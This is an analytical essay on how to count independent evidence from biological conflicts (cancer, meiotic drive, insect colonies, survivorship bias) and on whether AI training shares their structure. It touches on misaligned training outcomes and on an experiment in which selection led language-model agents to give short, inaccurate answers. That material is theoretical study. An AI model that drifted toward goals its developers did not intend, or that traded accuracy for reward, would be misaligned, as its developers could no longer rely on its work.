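The mammals with cancer illustrate the same problem. All 144 species have both hair and many cells, so we can't tell from the list alone whether having hair or having many cells causes cancer. We reject hair as the cause because birds and reptiles also get tumours, and because biologists know how mutations free cells from the normal limits on division.

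### A dispute over insect colonies

Biologists call an insect species eusocial when some members largely give up reproduction to help others raise young. Ants, bees and wasps are haplodiploid, meaning that their males develop from unfertilised eggs, and this makes full sisters unusually closely related. Hamilton suggested that this is why eusociality evolved so often in these insects. Suresh and Linksvayer, in *Eusociality evolved at a much higher rate in haplodiploid insects*, estimate that transitions to eusociality were 15 to 100 times as frequent in haplodiploid lineages as in others, depending on the definitions used.

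*No Evidence That Haplodiploidy Favours the Evolution of Eusociality* (Bonifacii, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from data on 5,678 species. Under the paper's broadest definition, eusociality arose 16 times in insects, 12 of them in haplodiploid lineages. But haplodiploidy evolved only once in the ancestry of ants, bees and wasps, so the paper counts all the origins of eusociality in that group as one test of Hamilton's idea. Parental care, monogamy or a powerful sting could explain those origins equally well.

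Haplodiploidy evolved about ten times across the insects, so there are ten comparisons between a haplodiploid group and a related group without it. Eusociality was more common in the haplodiploid group in three comparisons and less common in one, and the other six showed no difference. If haplodiploidy had no effect, at least three of the four comparisons that showed a difference would still favour the haplodiploid group nearly a third of the time.

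Bonifacii and colleagues call their test decisive, which seems too strong. They calculate that they would need about 30 informative comparisons for an 80 percent chance of detecting the three-to-one ratio if it were real. There may never be that many to make among insects. Their analysis is more convincing as an explanation of why the earlier support was weak than as evidence that haplodiploidy has no effect.

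The same problem affects Boomsma's claim that permanent worker castes evolved only from monogamous families. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* discusses an earlier finding that all eight origins of eusociality in ants, bees and wasps occurred in lineages whose females mated with only one male. If nearly all the ancestral species of ants, bees and wasps mated this way, we would expect this result whether or not monogamy helped eusociality evolve. The argument from relatedness may still be correct, but the eight origins support it much less than they seem to.

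### How often bodies, colonies and policing evolved

The number of origins also depends on definitions. Lamża (2023), in *Diversity of 'simple' multicellular eukaryotes*, identifies 45 independent multicellular lineages of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and thinks the true total is probably close to a hundred. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* gives a lower count, at least 14, because it assumes a single origin within each major group when the evidence is unclear.

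Most of these organisms have no body comparable to an animal's. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* (Madhani and Nejad Kourki, 2024) reports that complex multicellularity, with several levels of organisation and signalling between cells, evolved at most 11 times. Only animals and plants qualify without controversy. The cancer surveys include only animals, so they cover just one of these origins.

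*Risk management of solitary and eusocial reproduction* (2014) gives 12 to 15 origins of eusociality in insects and perhaps 20 to 25 in all animals. Bonifacii and colleagues count 16 origins in insects if helpers only have to assist breeders, 19 if individuals must become fixed in a caste before maturity, and only six if workers must be sterile and differ physically from queens. Four of those six were in haplodiploid lineages. *Life History and the Transitions to Eusociality in the Hymenoptera* (2021) counts five transitions to obligate eusociality among ants, bees and wasps alone. These disagreements are unsurprising, since biologists have to infer the social lives of extinct ancestors from their living descendants.

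Worker policing has no comparable total. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* notes that the known cases cluster among related species and include four species of honey bee. The nine wasps and one bee in Wenseleers and Ratnieks' data may represent only two origins of policing, since hornets and their closest relatives probably inherited it from a common ancestor, or three if it evolved separately in paper wasps. The sample is also skewed toward species where relatedness predicted policing, because researchers looked there first.

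Drive systems are even harder to count, because many have no visible effect and biologists find them only through breeding experiments or DNA sequencing. But drive systems are more clearly independent than the cases of policing are. For example, maize Ab10 and the t haplotype of mice work in quite different ways, and neither descends from the other.

### Four ways to count the same evidence

A small collection of well-studied cases shows how much the total depends on what counts as one case. It contains the 144 mammal species with a recorded cancer death, the ten insect species with policing data and seven drive systems (Ab10, the t haplotype, *Dox*, *Paris*, *SR*, *SD* and the *wtf* genes). The collection doesn't include every known case, and other choices would give different totals.

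| | Observed instances | Independent origins | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in mammals | 144 | 1 | 1 |
| Egg-laying by workers | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Drive | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 161 | 10 | 4 |

For cancer and egg-laying, the second column counts how many times the body or colony containing the conflict evolved independently. Animal bodies evolved once. Bees and wasps evolved colonies separately, but the nine wasps belong to a branch in which colonies probably evolved only once. For drive, the column counts how many times the drivers themselves evolved independently. The seven drivers use two broad mechanisms: Ab10 gets itself into the egg, and the other six remove or disable rival sperm or spores.

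The fourth count, by selection structure, gives one or two cases. If the structure is defined as selection within a group opposing selection between groups, as in the Price equation, all 161 instances share it. If Queller's distinction between unions of relatives and unions of non-relatives matters, there are two structures.

The largest fall, from 161 to ten, comes almost entirely from cancer. But each ordinary tumour evolves afresh, even though the animal's body does not, so counting every tumour as a new origin of defection would give a very different count. Drive raises the opposite problem, because the seven drivers have separate origins but all exploit meiosis, which biologists generally think evolved once, in an ancestor of all living eukaryotes.

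These counts exclude the human example, which is not a conflict case. There is only one human case, however many conflict cases the table contains.

### Which count to use

The right count depends on what you want to predict. A vet who wants to know a ferret's risk of cancer should count ferrets. Their shared ancestry makes past ferrets a better guide to the next one, which will share it too. Similarly, a zoologist who discovers a new mammal can expect it to get cancer because so many of its relatives do.

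Shared ancestry becomes a problem when a prediction extends beyond the group that shares it. When the question is whether complex bodies in general produce cheating cells, each separate origin of complex bodies counts as one case. Animals are therefore a single case, however many species pathologists examine, and further cases would have to come from plants, fungi or seaweeds.

Testing whether evolved wholes in general tend to contain defecting parts requires different kinds of wholes, so four, the number of mechanisms, is closer to the right count. A prediction about something that doesn't reproduce would require cases that differ in selection structure, and the collection has at most two. Citing the number of species for such a broad claim makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

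### Effective sample size

Related cases are rarely exact copies of one another, so the best count usually lies between the number of cases and the number of families they belong to. If *n* cases all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, they carry as much information about the average as

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. This number is the effective sample size. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For independent cases that each have variance *σ*², the average has variance *σ*²/*n*. A correlation between every pair of cases raises this to *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*, and *n*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of independent cases whose average would have the same variance.

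Suppose someone has 40 conflict cases, ten for each of four mechanisms. If the mechanisms are independent of one another and the correlation within each is 0.8, each set of ten is worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.22 cases. The four sets together are worth about 4.9. But if all 40 cases share a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because they have the same selection structure, they are worth 40/(1 + 39 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Other correlations give these results:

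| Correlation *ρ* | Four independent families of ten | All 40 in one family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 21.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |

Within one family, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 1.25 when *ρ* is 0.8. Doubling the number of cases in that family from 40 to 80 would add less than 0.01 to the effective sample size, while adding one case from an independent family would increase it by 1.

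These differences greatly affect what we can infer about *p*, the unknown fraction of processes that produce mismatched goals. Suppose, generously, that all 40 cases were mismatches, and that every value of *p* initially seemed equally likely. If the cases were independent, the central 95 percent range for *p* would begin at about 0.91. If we treat the effective sample size as a number of cases, which is only a rough approximation, the range begins at about 0.53 for 4.9 cases and 0.19 for 1.2 cases, barely above the 0.16 from the human case alone.

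The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. Nobody has measured how strongly the conflict cases are correlated in the sense that matters here. To estimate *ρ*, a researcher would need cases with different outcomes, to see whether related systems tend to have the same one, but lists of conflicts include only systems in which a conflict occurred. A biologist could estimate how similar cancer rates are within families of mammals, but this would not tell us how much we can infer about drive in maize from cancer in mammals.

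### When varied evidence is stronger

Evidence from several different sources is usually more convincing than repeated evidence from one. Elliott Sober's *Independent Evidence About a Common Cause* (1989) examines the assumptions behind this preference when we infer a cause from its effects. Effects of the same cause tend to occur together, so they are not independent in the ordinary sense. They can still be independent given the cause, meaning that once we know whether the cause is present, observing one effect doesn't help us predict the other.

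Suppose each of two cases of conflict is twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the cases are independent whether or not the hypothesis is true, observing both multiplies its odds by four. If both cases inherited their conflict from the same ancestor, the second adds no evidence and the odds only double.

Drive and cancer share a selection structure, which weakens them as evidence for some hypotheses but not others. They ought to share it if the hypothesis is that this structure produces conflict, and they can still count as two pieces of evidence. But if the hypothesis is that optimisation of any kind produces conflict, the shared structure could explain both cases instead, so they count as little more than one. The argument about AI needs this broader hypothesis unless training has the same structure.

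Variety does not always help, as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann show in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In a simple version of their model, each source of evidence has a probability *r* of being reliable. A reliable source reports the truth about the hypothesis, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with probability *a* whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive reports multiply the odds of the hypothesis by

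- 1 + *r*/((1 − *r*)*a*²) if both come from the same source
- (1 + *r*/((1 − *r*)*a*))² if they come from two independent sources.

| Chance a source is reliable, *r* | Chance an unreliable source is positive, *a* | Same source twice | Two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 38.5 | 72.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

In the first row, a second report from the same source is more useful than a report from a new one. We start with good reason to doubt the source, but an unreliable source would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the repetition suggests that it is reliable. In the second row, we already trust the sources fairly well, so a report from a new source is more useful.

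The third row is closest to the conflict cases. Here, a kind of system is a reliable source if its outcome reflects a general tendency rather than its own peculiarities. Writers choose systems because they contain conflicts, so even an unreliable source on their list will be positive, and *a* is close to 1. Variety still helps, but only a little. A random sample of systems would be more informative because it could have included systems without conflict.

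### Parasites in Tierra

Digital evolution provides cases that share no ancestry with living things. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions, by hand. Random changes to the instructions produced variants, and the system deleted programs as memory filled.

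Parasites soon appeared, as Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). One kind had only 45 instructions and no copying routine, so it ran the copying routine of a neighbouring program. Because it was short, it took less time to copy. When parasites became too common, they ran short of hosts. Programs that resisted the parasites then evolved, followed by others that used the parasites' processing time to copy themselves.

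Ray did not write the parasites in Tierra, and they inherited nothing from viruses or transposable elements, so Tierra adds a new origin if we count by ancestry. It also shows that parasites don't depend on the chemistry of DNA or cells. Repeated runs add much less, because they start from the same program and follow the same rules, much as related species share an ancestor.

Tierra doesn't add an independent case if we count by selection structure. Ray built in copying, random errors and competition for limited space, and let programs run one another's code. Koonin and colleagues assume very similar conditions when they argue that genetic parasites are inevitable. Tierra is therefore good evidence that these conditions are enough to produce parasites, but not evidence about what happens without them. If Ray had allowed programs to run only their own code, this kind of parasite could not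 have evolved.

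## What the record leaves out

Anyone who runs Tierra can log every program, including those that leave no descendants, but biologists have no such record of living things. Bourke warns that any lineage driven extinct by internal conflict would not be around today, so the stability of the bodies and colonies we see cannot show everything that conflict has done. Ignoring these worst failures leads to survivorship bias, which could make the conflict cases look too reassuring.

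### How large the bias could be

Suppose parts begin to defect in many separate lineages. A share *s* of the lineages evolves effective suppression, and all of these survive to the present. (Earlier, *s* was the share of defections that suppressors stop.) Each of the other lineages survives with probability *e*. The share of surviving lineages that have suppression is then

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*)

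Take 1,000 lineages, with *s* at 0.3 and *e* at 0.05. The 300 with suppression all survive, along with 35 of the other 700. A biologist who examines all 335 survivors will find suppression in 90 percent of them and may conclude that it nearly always evolves, although it failed to evolve in 70 percent of the original lineages. Other values give these shares among the survivors:

| True share with suppression | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.05 |
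|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 68% | 90% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 92% | 98% |

Survivorship multiplies the odds of suppression by 1/*e*, so we can also calculate the true share with suppression from the share among survivors, but only if we know *e*, which we cannot determine from the survivors alone. When 90 percent of survivors have suppression, the true share was 90 percent if *e* is 1, 64 percent if it is 0.2, and only 8 percent if it is 0.01.

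The bias also grows with time. If lineages without suppression halved in number every ten million years while the others held steady, 5 percent of them would remain after about 43 million years and 0.1 percent after 100 million. The conflicts in the first animal bodies are far older than that, so even a small difference in extinction rates could have eliminated nearly every lineage that failed to suppress them.

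All of this depends on whether unsuppressed conflict destroys lineages. There is experimental evidence that sex-chromosome drive can destroy whole populations.

### Drivers that destroy populations

In 1967 Hamilton modelled a "driving" Y chromosome, one that gets into more than half of a male's offspring. Such a male has mostly sons, who inherit the chromosome and also have mostly sons. *Evolutionary decay and the prospects for long-term disease intervention* (Bull, 2015) describes how selection in this model favours Y chromosomes that produce an ever larger excess of sons, and how Hamilton proposed using one to wipe out a pest. A shortage of females does not stop the process, because it hurts males with a driving Y and males with an ordinary Y alike, and the driving Y still reaches more sons.

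Terry Lyttle tested the idea in fruit flies within a decade. Lyttle used X-rays to break and rejoin chromosomes at random, then searched among hundreds of flies for males in which the Y had fused with the chromosome that carries *Segregation Distorter*. These males had almost only sons, and so did their sons. Lyttle put some of them into cages of about 1,000 flies that had no known resistance to the driver. The cages had three kinds of outcome:

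- In some, the fused Y took over, females disappeared and the population died out, usually within about seven generations.
- In others, the distortion was incomplete and some daughters survived. The fused Y still took over, but weak suppressors accumulated and the distortion gradually declined.
- In one, the flies escaped by changing which chromosomes make a female. A fruit fly's sex depends on how many X chromosomes it has, so flies with two X chromosomes and a fused Y were female and kept the population going, though with low fertility.

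Lyttle (1981), in *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .3*, describes the gradual build-up of suppressors as the normal response. The fused Y also did less well against wild-type populations that already had suppressors of *Segregation Distorter*.

A biologist who sampled only the flies still alive after the experiment would find weakened drive, suppressors and one unusual system of sex determination. That sample would make it look as though fruit flies always find a way to cope with a driving Y.

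Tom Price, Gregory Hurst and Nina Wedell ran a similar test with *SR*, the natural driver that has lasted more than a million years without a known suppressor. *Polyandry prevents extinction* (2010) reports that mating with several males protects *Drosophila pseudoobscura* populations from it. According to the University of Exeter's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction?*, the researchers restricted females to one mate in 12 populations. Five of these ran out of males and died out over 15 generations, the fastest within nine. No population died out if its females could mate with several males. If the risk stayed the same, only about a fifth of the single-mating populations would last 45 generations, which would take a few years.

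In the laboratory, allowing females one extra mating was enough to stop the selfish gene *SR* from spreading. Wild populations fit this result. Price, Bretman and colleagues (2014), in *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?*, genotyped the offspring of wild females from seven places between Arizona and Montana. The median female's brood had an estimated 1.62 fathers at the southern end, where *SR* is most common, and 1.96 at the northern end.

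Inherited bacteria can also drive populations extinct. One bacterium that distorts the sex ratio of parasitic wasps can spread through *superparasitism*, in which a wasp lays eggs in a host that already contains another wasp's young. In *Superparasitism Drives Heritable Symbiont Epidemiology and Host Sex Ratio in a Wasp*, when food was scarce, five infected populations died out, compared with one uninfected population.

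### Why the surviving drivers may be mild

A driving X chromosome can destroy a population even if some of a male's working sperm don't carry it. Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, extended Hamilton's model to driving X chromosomes of different strengths, measured as the share of a male's working sperm that carry the driving X. At 100 percent, the population grew briefly and then collapsed. It died out more slowly at 80 and 90 percent and kept growing at 60 and 70 percent, with the threshold at 75 percent.

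A short calculation explains the threshold. Once the driver has taken over and males are scarce, a male has to leave at least one son on average to replace himself. If he can father at most *m* offspring, the population shrinks when the share of daughters exceeds

1 − 1/*m*

A threshold of 75 percent corresponds to four offspring per male. With ten offspring per male, the threshold would be 90 percent, so species whose males can fertilise many females can tolerate stronger drivers.

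Meng and Yamashita studied *Stellate*, a set of genes on the X chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster* that a suppressor on the Y normally silences. When *Stellate* is moderately active, it makes a protein that usually ends up with the Y after the first division of meiosis and later ruins the sperm that contain it. But at the second division, the protein usually goes into only one of the two new cells, so about half of the sperm with a Y escape. The average strength across experiments was 73 percent, just below the threshold.

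Meng and Yamashita propose that this built-in weakness keeps the driver from destroying its hosts, but it need not have evolved for that purpose. Within a population, a stronger driver generally beats a weaker one, and in their own model weak drivers also take over, only more slowly. If strong drivers arose in some populations and wiped them out, the drivers left for geneticists to study would tend to be mild, even if selection within populations never favored mildness. Males with *SR* have only daughters, yet the species survives, so the threshold is not absolute.

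There is little evidence of gene drives causing extinction in the wild. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* cites one crash, in which an X-chromosome driver left a population of *Drosophila neotestacea* in Washington State with only females. Fisher, White and colleagues (2025), in *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency*, call such extinctions "inherently hard to verify". A geneticist would have to sample a fly population shortly before it vanished, and immigrants might repopulate the site by the next summer. The cage experiments establish that *e* can be close to zero for an isolated population with a strong driver and no defences, but nobody knows its value for whole species.

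### The Cape honeybee

Beekeepers could watch parasitic workers of the Cape honeybee destroy colonies. In their native range on the South African coast, Cape workers rarely reproduce while their colony has a queen. But they can enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, the savanna honeybee, and lay eggs there even when the queen is present. According to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, the invaded colony then loses its queen, and the parasites lay eggs but do not gather food. The colony dwindles and dies, while the parasites' offspring move on to other nests.

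Parasitic worker bees have killed thousands of savanna honeybee colonies a year since 1990, according to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*. The parasites are near-identical descendants of a single worker and now occupy about 275,000 square kilometres, though some host colonies resist them.

Beekeepers noticed because the colonies were their livelihood. If a similar line of workers had arisen on an island 10,000 years ago, killed every colony and then died out for lack of hosts, biologists today would probably find an island without honeybees and have no reason to suspect that workers had killed the colonies.

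The colonies that die belong to a different subspecies from the parasite, so their deaths are closer to an infection than to the destruction of a colony by its own members. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* points out that such a parasite, like a transmissible cancer, is often a close relative of its victims, which helps it get past their defences. A general parasite would have to evolve that ability from scratch.

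### Asexual lineages

The family tree of living species can still contain indirect evidence of extinct lineages that left no fossils. Asexual animals and plants are the usual example. A female who reproduces without a male passes all of her genes to each daughter instead of half, so a gene that causes asexual reproduction can spread rapidly. If this advantage alone determined the outcome, asexual species should be common and many should be old, but most are young and scattered across the family tree, and their nearest relatives reproduce sexually.

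Many biologists infer that species often become asexual but rarely last long afterwards. Without sex, a lineage cannot easily separate its good mutations from its bad ones, so harmful mutations build up and adaptation slows. On this view, today's asexual species are the latest in a long series, and most of the earlier ones are extinct.

The inference is open to dispute because new lineages of any kind start out small, and most small groups eventually die out. Asexual lineages could therefore be mostly young and scattered even if they were no more likely than others to go extinct. To show a higher risk, biologists have to compare asexual groups with sexual groups that started equally small. Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that live in fresh water and damp moss, are also one apparent exception. They have no known males and seem to have lasted for tens of millions of years, though some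 genetic evidence suggests that they occasionally exchange genes.

Even if the usual inference is correct, it supports Bourke's warning only in part. A gene for asexual reproduction resembles a driver, since it gains a quick advantage in transmission at a long-term cost to the lineage. But asexual lineages probably die out because mutations build up, not because their parts conflict, and without sex a harmful selfish element loses its route into other lineages. The asexual twigs are evidence that selection within a species can favour something that later drives it extinct, but they don't show how often selfish elements, cheating cells or laying workers have done the same.

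### Drivers that nobody notices

Survivorship makes suppression look more common than it was. Other biases work against this, because successful suppression also makes a conflict hard to see.

Geneticists can detect a driver only while some carriers also have a non-driving copy, which is passed on less often. Once every copy of the chromosome in the population has the driver, each parent passes on one of two driving copies and inheritance looks fair again. Bull notes that a gene with a transmission advantage would normally reach this point quickly. Geneticists could discover the t haplotype and *Segregation Distorter* because two copies kill or sterilise, which prevented either from spreading to the whole population. The classic examples were therefore unusually harmful, and a harmless driver might have spread through the species long before anyone looked.

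A driver can also go unnoticed because it has been suppressed. *Reduced Polymorphism Associated with X Chromosome Meiotic Drive in the Stalk-Eyed Fly* notes that suppressors can mask drive completely. *Overdrive*, a suppressed driver in the Colombian subspecies of *D. pseudoobscura*, had no visible effect within that subspecies. Researchers found it only by crossing those flies with flies from the United States. The hybrid males seemed sterile, but as they aged they produced a few working sperm and fathered mostly daughters.

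Hybrids may reveal many such conflicts. When two species cross, the offspring with two different sex chromosomes are more likely than their siblings to be sterile or die, a pattern called Haldane's rule. One theory in *100 years of Haldane's rule* attributes it to drivers and suppressors that cancel out within each species but no longer match in hybrids. Support for it has risen and fallen over time.

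Hanlon and Hawley (2023), in *B chromosomes reveal a female meiotic drive suppression system in Drosophila melanogaster*, exposed hidden suppression without using hybrids. B chromosomes are extra chromosomes that an animal can live without, and the ones in their flies normally showed no drive. When females had both a broken copy of a gene that regulates female meiosis and a rearranged chromosome that geneticists use as a laboratory tool, the B chromosomes reached more than their fair share of offspring. This showed that something in ordinary flies had been suppressing their drive.

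Researchers also look for drivers unevenly. Price and colleagues think the known sample is probably heavily biased towards flies, mice and other laboratory species, and towards strong sex-ratio distorters, because a brood with no sons is easy to spot. A driver that is passed to 55 percent of offspring and has no other effect could go unnoticed even in a species that geneticists have bred for a century.

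These gaps in discovery can be as large as the gaps left by extinction. Suppose suppressors have silenced 80 out of 100 drivers, and geneticists find 5 percent of the silenced drivers and half of the active ones. They will know of four silenced drivers and ten active ones, and suppression will appear to fail 71 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. Both biases fit into one expression:

observed odds of suppression = true odds × (chance of finding a suppressed conflict / chance of finding an active one) / *e*

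If the ratio of discovery rates is 0.1 and *e* is 0.05, the two biases nearly cancel, and the observed odds are twice the true odds. A true share of 30 percent would then look like 46 percent instead of 90 percent. Nobody has measured either number for wild populations, so we cannot be sure of the direction of the overall error for drive.

### How the cases differ

Survivorship distorts a case most when failure destroys everything that would have recorded it.

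| Case | What a severe failure destroys | Can biologists still see failures? | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on a sex chromosome | A population, perhaps a species | Seldom outside the laboratory | Large |
| Drive on other chromosomes | Usually some of a carrier's offspring | Some, but many drivers become invisible | Mixed |
| Ordinary cancer | One animal | Yes, in examinations after death | Small |
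| Transmissible cancers and parasitic workers | Many hosts, perhaps a whole population | Only while some hosts remain | Possibly large |
| Egg-laying by workers | Some of the colony's work and brood | Yes, by counting eggs and ovaries | Small |

Cancer is the easiest case to observe because it kills individuals within lineages that survive. When a ferret dies of a tumour, a pathologist can examine its body, and many other ferrets are still alive. The zoo surveys could therefore include tens of thousands of such deaths and survivals. They have other flaws, but they do not need data from extinct species to estimate how often living ones get cancer.

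Extinct species matter to the question of how well bodies in general control their cells. Elephants and whales may have a low cancer risk per cell partly because lineages that grew large without better defences didn't last. Those lineages would have had many tumours, and may have shrunk again or died out. Selection within species can produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from living animals alone how much each process contributed.

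The record of worker egg-laying is also missing few cases, since colonies usually survive it. A lineage can survive even when its colony system fails. Some sweat bees descend from social ancestors but now nest alone, though conflict may not be the reason they changed. A biologist who surveys only social species would miss these living lineages.

### The missing technological species

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, the post that counts humans as a success because of their numbers, Jacob Cannell notes that nobody seems to have found the ruins we should expect if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing. Cannell infers from this absence that such failures are uncommon, and treats the human case as a reason for hope about AI.

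This inference needs a large number of chances. Suppose Earth would be expected to have produced *λ* earlier technological species, a fraction *f* of such species die out, and we would have found the remains of a fraction *v* of those. If they arise independently, the probability of finding no remains is about

e<sup>−*λfv*</sup>

(Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) If every such species died out and detection were perfect, the probability of finding nothing would be below 1 percent with *λ* at 5, but about 90 percent with *λ* at 0.1. Finding nothing would therefore be strong evidence against universal extinction in the first case, but not in the second. We know of one technological species in about four billion years of life, which gives little reason to think that *λ* is large. And *v* may be small, since few buildings would be recognisable after tens of millions of years.

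One commenter below the post raises a similar objection, listing three explanations for the missing extinctions. Misalignment may be rare. It may be common among intelligent species, but such species may be rare. Or intelligence may usually lead a species to move beyond biology, so that the transition happens only once. The commenter says nobody knows which is right, but favours a combination of the second and third. The second explanation is compatible with a high rate of failure, so the missing extinctions do not show that misalignment is rare.

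Human survival is weak evidence for a different reason. Cannell concedes that we would not be here to discuss the matter if such failures had been too common while our brains evolved. In the survivorship formula, this is the case where *e* is zero. If failed lineages never contain anyone who asks the question, everyone who asks belongs to a successful lineage, whether the chance of success is nearly 100 percent or one in a million.

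One counterargument, given in a footnote to the post, is that successful civilisations might run many simulations of their own past, in which case most observers with a history like ours would be in one that turns out well. Even if we accept that, it is a reason to expect our own history to turn out well, not a reason to think success is more common among intelligent species.

The observer effect is only partial, because a species could build cities, invent contraception and die out thousands of years later. Its members would have had time to ask the question, but before the decline began they too would have seen a growing population and no sign of failure. Cannell rightly objects that nobody can use a prediction of human extinction as evidence for that same prediction. Even so, the lack of a disaster so far is not enough to tell a species that will last from one that is early in its history.

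### What counts as success for natural selection

Cannell's critics also reject the standard by which humans count as a success, because they think selection favours relative frequency rather than total numbers. TekhneMakre adds that the example of a gene that spreads while lowering everyone's reproduction assumes limited room for the species. While a population is still expanding into empty territory, selection comes closer to favouring genes that raise the total.

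Another commenter finds this standard absurd, because a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger groups, and that a gene like TekhneMakre's would create pressure for defences, as transposable elements have. The critics answer that nearly all the selection that shaped organisms happened among genes within a species rather than between species.

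The cage experiments support the critics on the main point. Lyttle's fused Y chromosome and *SR* both spread because they outcompeted other chromosomes, and they kept spreading as their populations died out. Selection kept favoring them even after their total number of copies began to fall.

Cannell is right that populations with defences outlast those without them. But if we take the survival of the species as the goal of evolution, every living species counts as a success, because the species that failed are extinct. One critic in the discussion similarly complains that misalignment becomes impossible by definition if someone runs a large search, picks out an extreme result and then claims that result was the goal all along.

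The degree of failure also matters. One commenter separates three claims about a learning process that rewards some result X. The first is that the trained system will not necessarily want X. Humans are an example, since few people donate sperm or eggs as often as they can. The second is that the trained system cannot possibly want X, which is false if even one person has deliberately tried to maximise their genetic fitness. The third is that the system has some probability of failing catastrophically to achieve X unless someone takes special care to prevent it. The commenter agrees with Cannell that humans have not failed catastrophically so far, but refuses to derive that probability from evolution, because it depends on the details of the learning process.

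## Whether training a neural network has the same structure

The conflict cases are relevant to AI only if something in training could defect the way genes, cells and workers do. Developers build AI systems in several ways, from adjusting a single network to copying and selecting whole agents, and some of these resemble the conflict cases more than others.

### What a conflict case requires

The conflict cases share four features:

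1. The parts copy themselves. Genes, cells and workers all have descendants.
2. The parts differ in ways that their copies inherit.
3. A part has a route to transmission other than the success of the whole, such as disabling rival sperm, outgrowing neighbouring cells or laying eggs.
4. The wholes also compete, so selection among them can favour cooperation and suppressors.

The first three make defection possible. The fourth explains why there is a working whole to exploit, and where its defences come from.

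| Requirement | Gradient descent on one network | Selection among model versions | Populations of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts copy themselves | No | Only along with the whole model | Usually only along with the whole agent |
| Inherited differences among parts | Weights differ but have no descendants | Yes, between versions | Yes, in prompts, code or weights |
| A separate route to transmission | Almost none | Possible when developers reuse components | Possible when agents exchange pieces |
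| Selection among wholes | No, there is only one | Yes | Yes |

### One network

The natural candidates for a network's parts are its weights or its circuits, which are groups of weights that carry out a computation. Circuits do not have offspring. The training software overwrites the weights at every step and their number stays fixed, so a successful circuit cannot fill the network with copies of itself.

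The third requirement matters most. Every update follows the slope of the whole network's loss, so training weakens any circuit that raises the loss, whatever else it does. Scott and West's distorters can spread because biased inheritance makes up for the harm they do, but gradient descent has no counterpart to that bias.

Many training programs use momentum or weight decay, which are minor exceptions because they change weights for reasons other than the current slope. Momentum keeps a weight moving in the direction of its recent updates, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Neither favours circuits that harm the network. A circuit that stays inactive on all the training data has a slope of zero, so training barely changes it. It could cause trouble later if new inputs activate it, but it has gained nothing at the expense of other circuits, so it is more like a hidden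 mutation than a driver mutation in cancer.

### Model versions and populations of agents

Developers also select among whole models. They train several, keep those that do well in tests and build the next version from them. Copying a model copies all its weights together, much as an asexual animal passes on its whole genome, so developers keep or discard a harmful circuit along with the rest of its model.

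Components that developers reuse separately are less tied to any one model. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures, datasets and training environments from earlier ones. A dataset might spread because it is free and convenient, even if it makes models slightly worse. But people do the copying and can stop when they notice the problem.

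Some methods also combine pieces of two parents in one offspring, which is called crossover. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes algorithms that keep many variants of an agent and apply selection, mutation and crossover. Crossover lets a harmful piece enter new lineages, which Ågren and Clark consider essential for selfish genetic elements. The piece would still need some way to reach more than its fair share of the offspring.

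In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a population without crossover. Each run had 20 agents that used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions that come before every task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents all answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and earned 100 units for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. Agents started with 1,000 units, and the software removed any that went bankrupt. To replace them, the language model rewrote the prompts of agents chosen at random from the five most profitable. The agents did not know the rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. In a third condition, the software removed two random agents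 per round and copied random survivors.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The payment rules explain most of this. An agent breaks even at 80 percent accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens in the second. The average starting agent would have lost about 210 units a round in either market and gone bankrupt in the fifth round. In the second market, agents that worked through the problem step by step paid for every step, so prompts that led to short answers spread. Accuracy collapsed, even though it didn't affect payment in that market, because agents that wrote less were also less accurate (correlation 0.82). In eight of that market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from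 a single founder. Without selection, the changes were not statistically significant.

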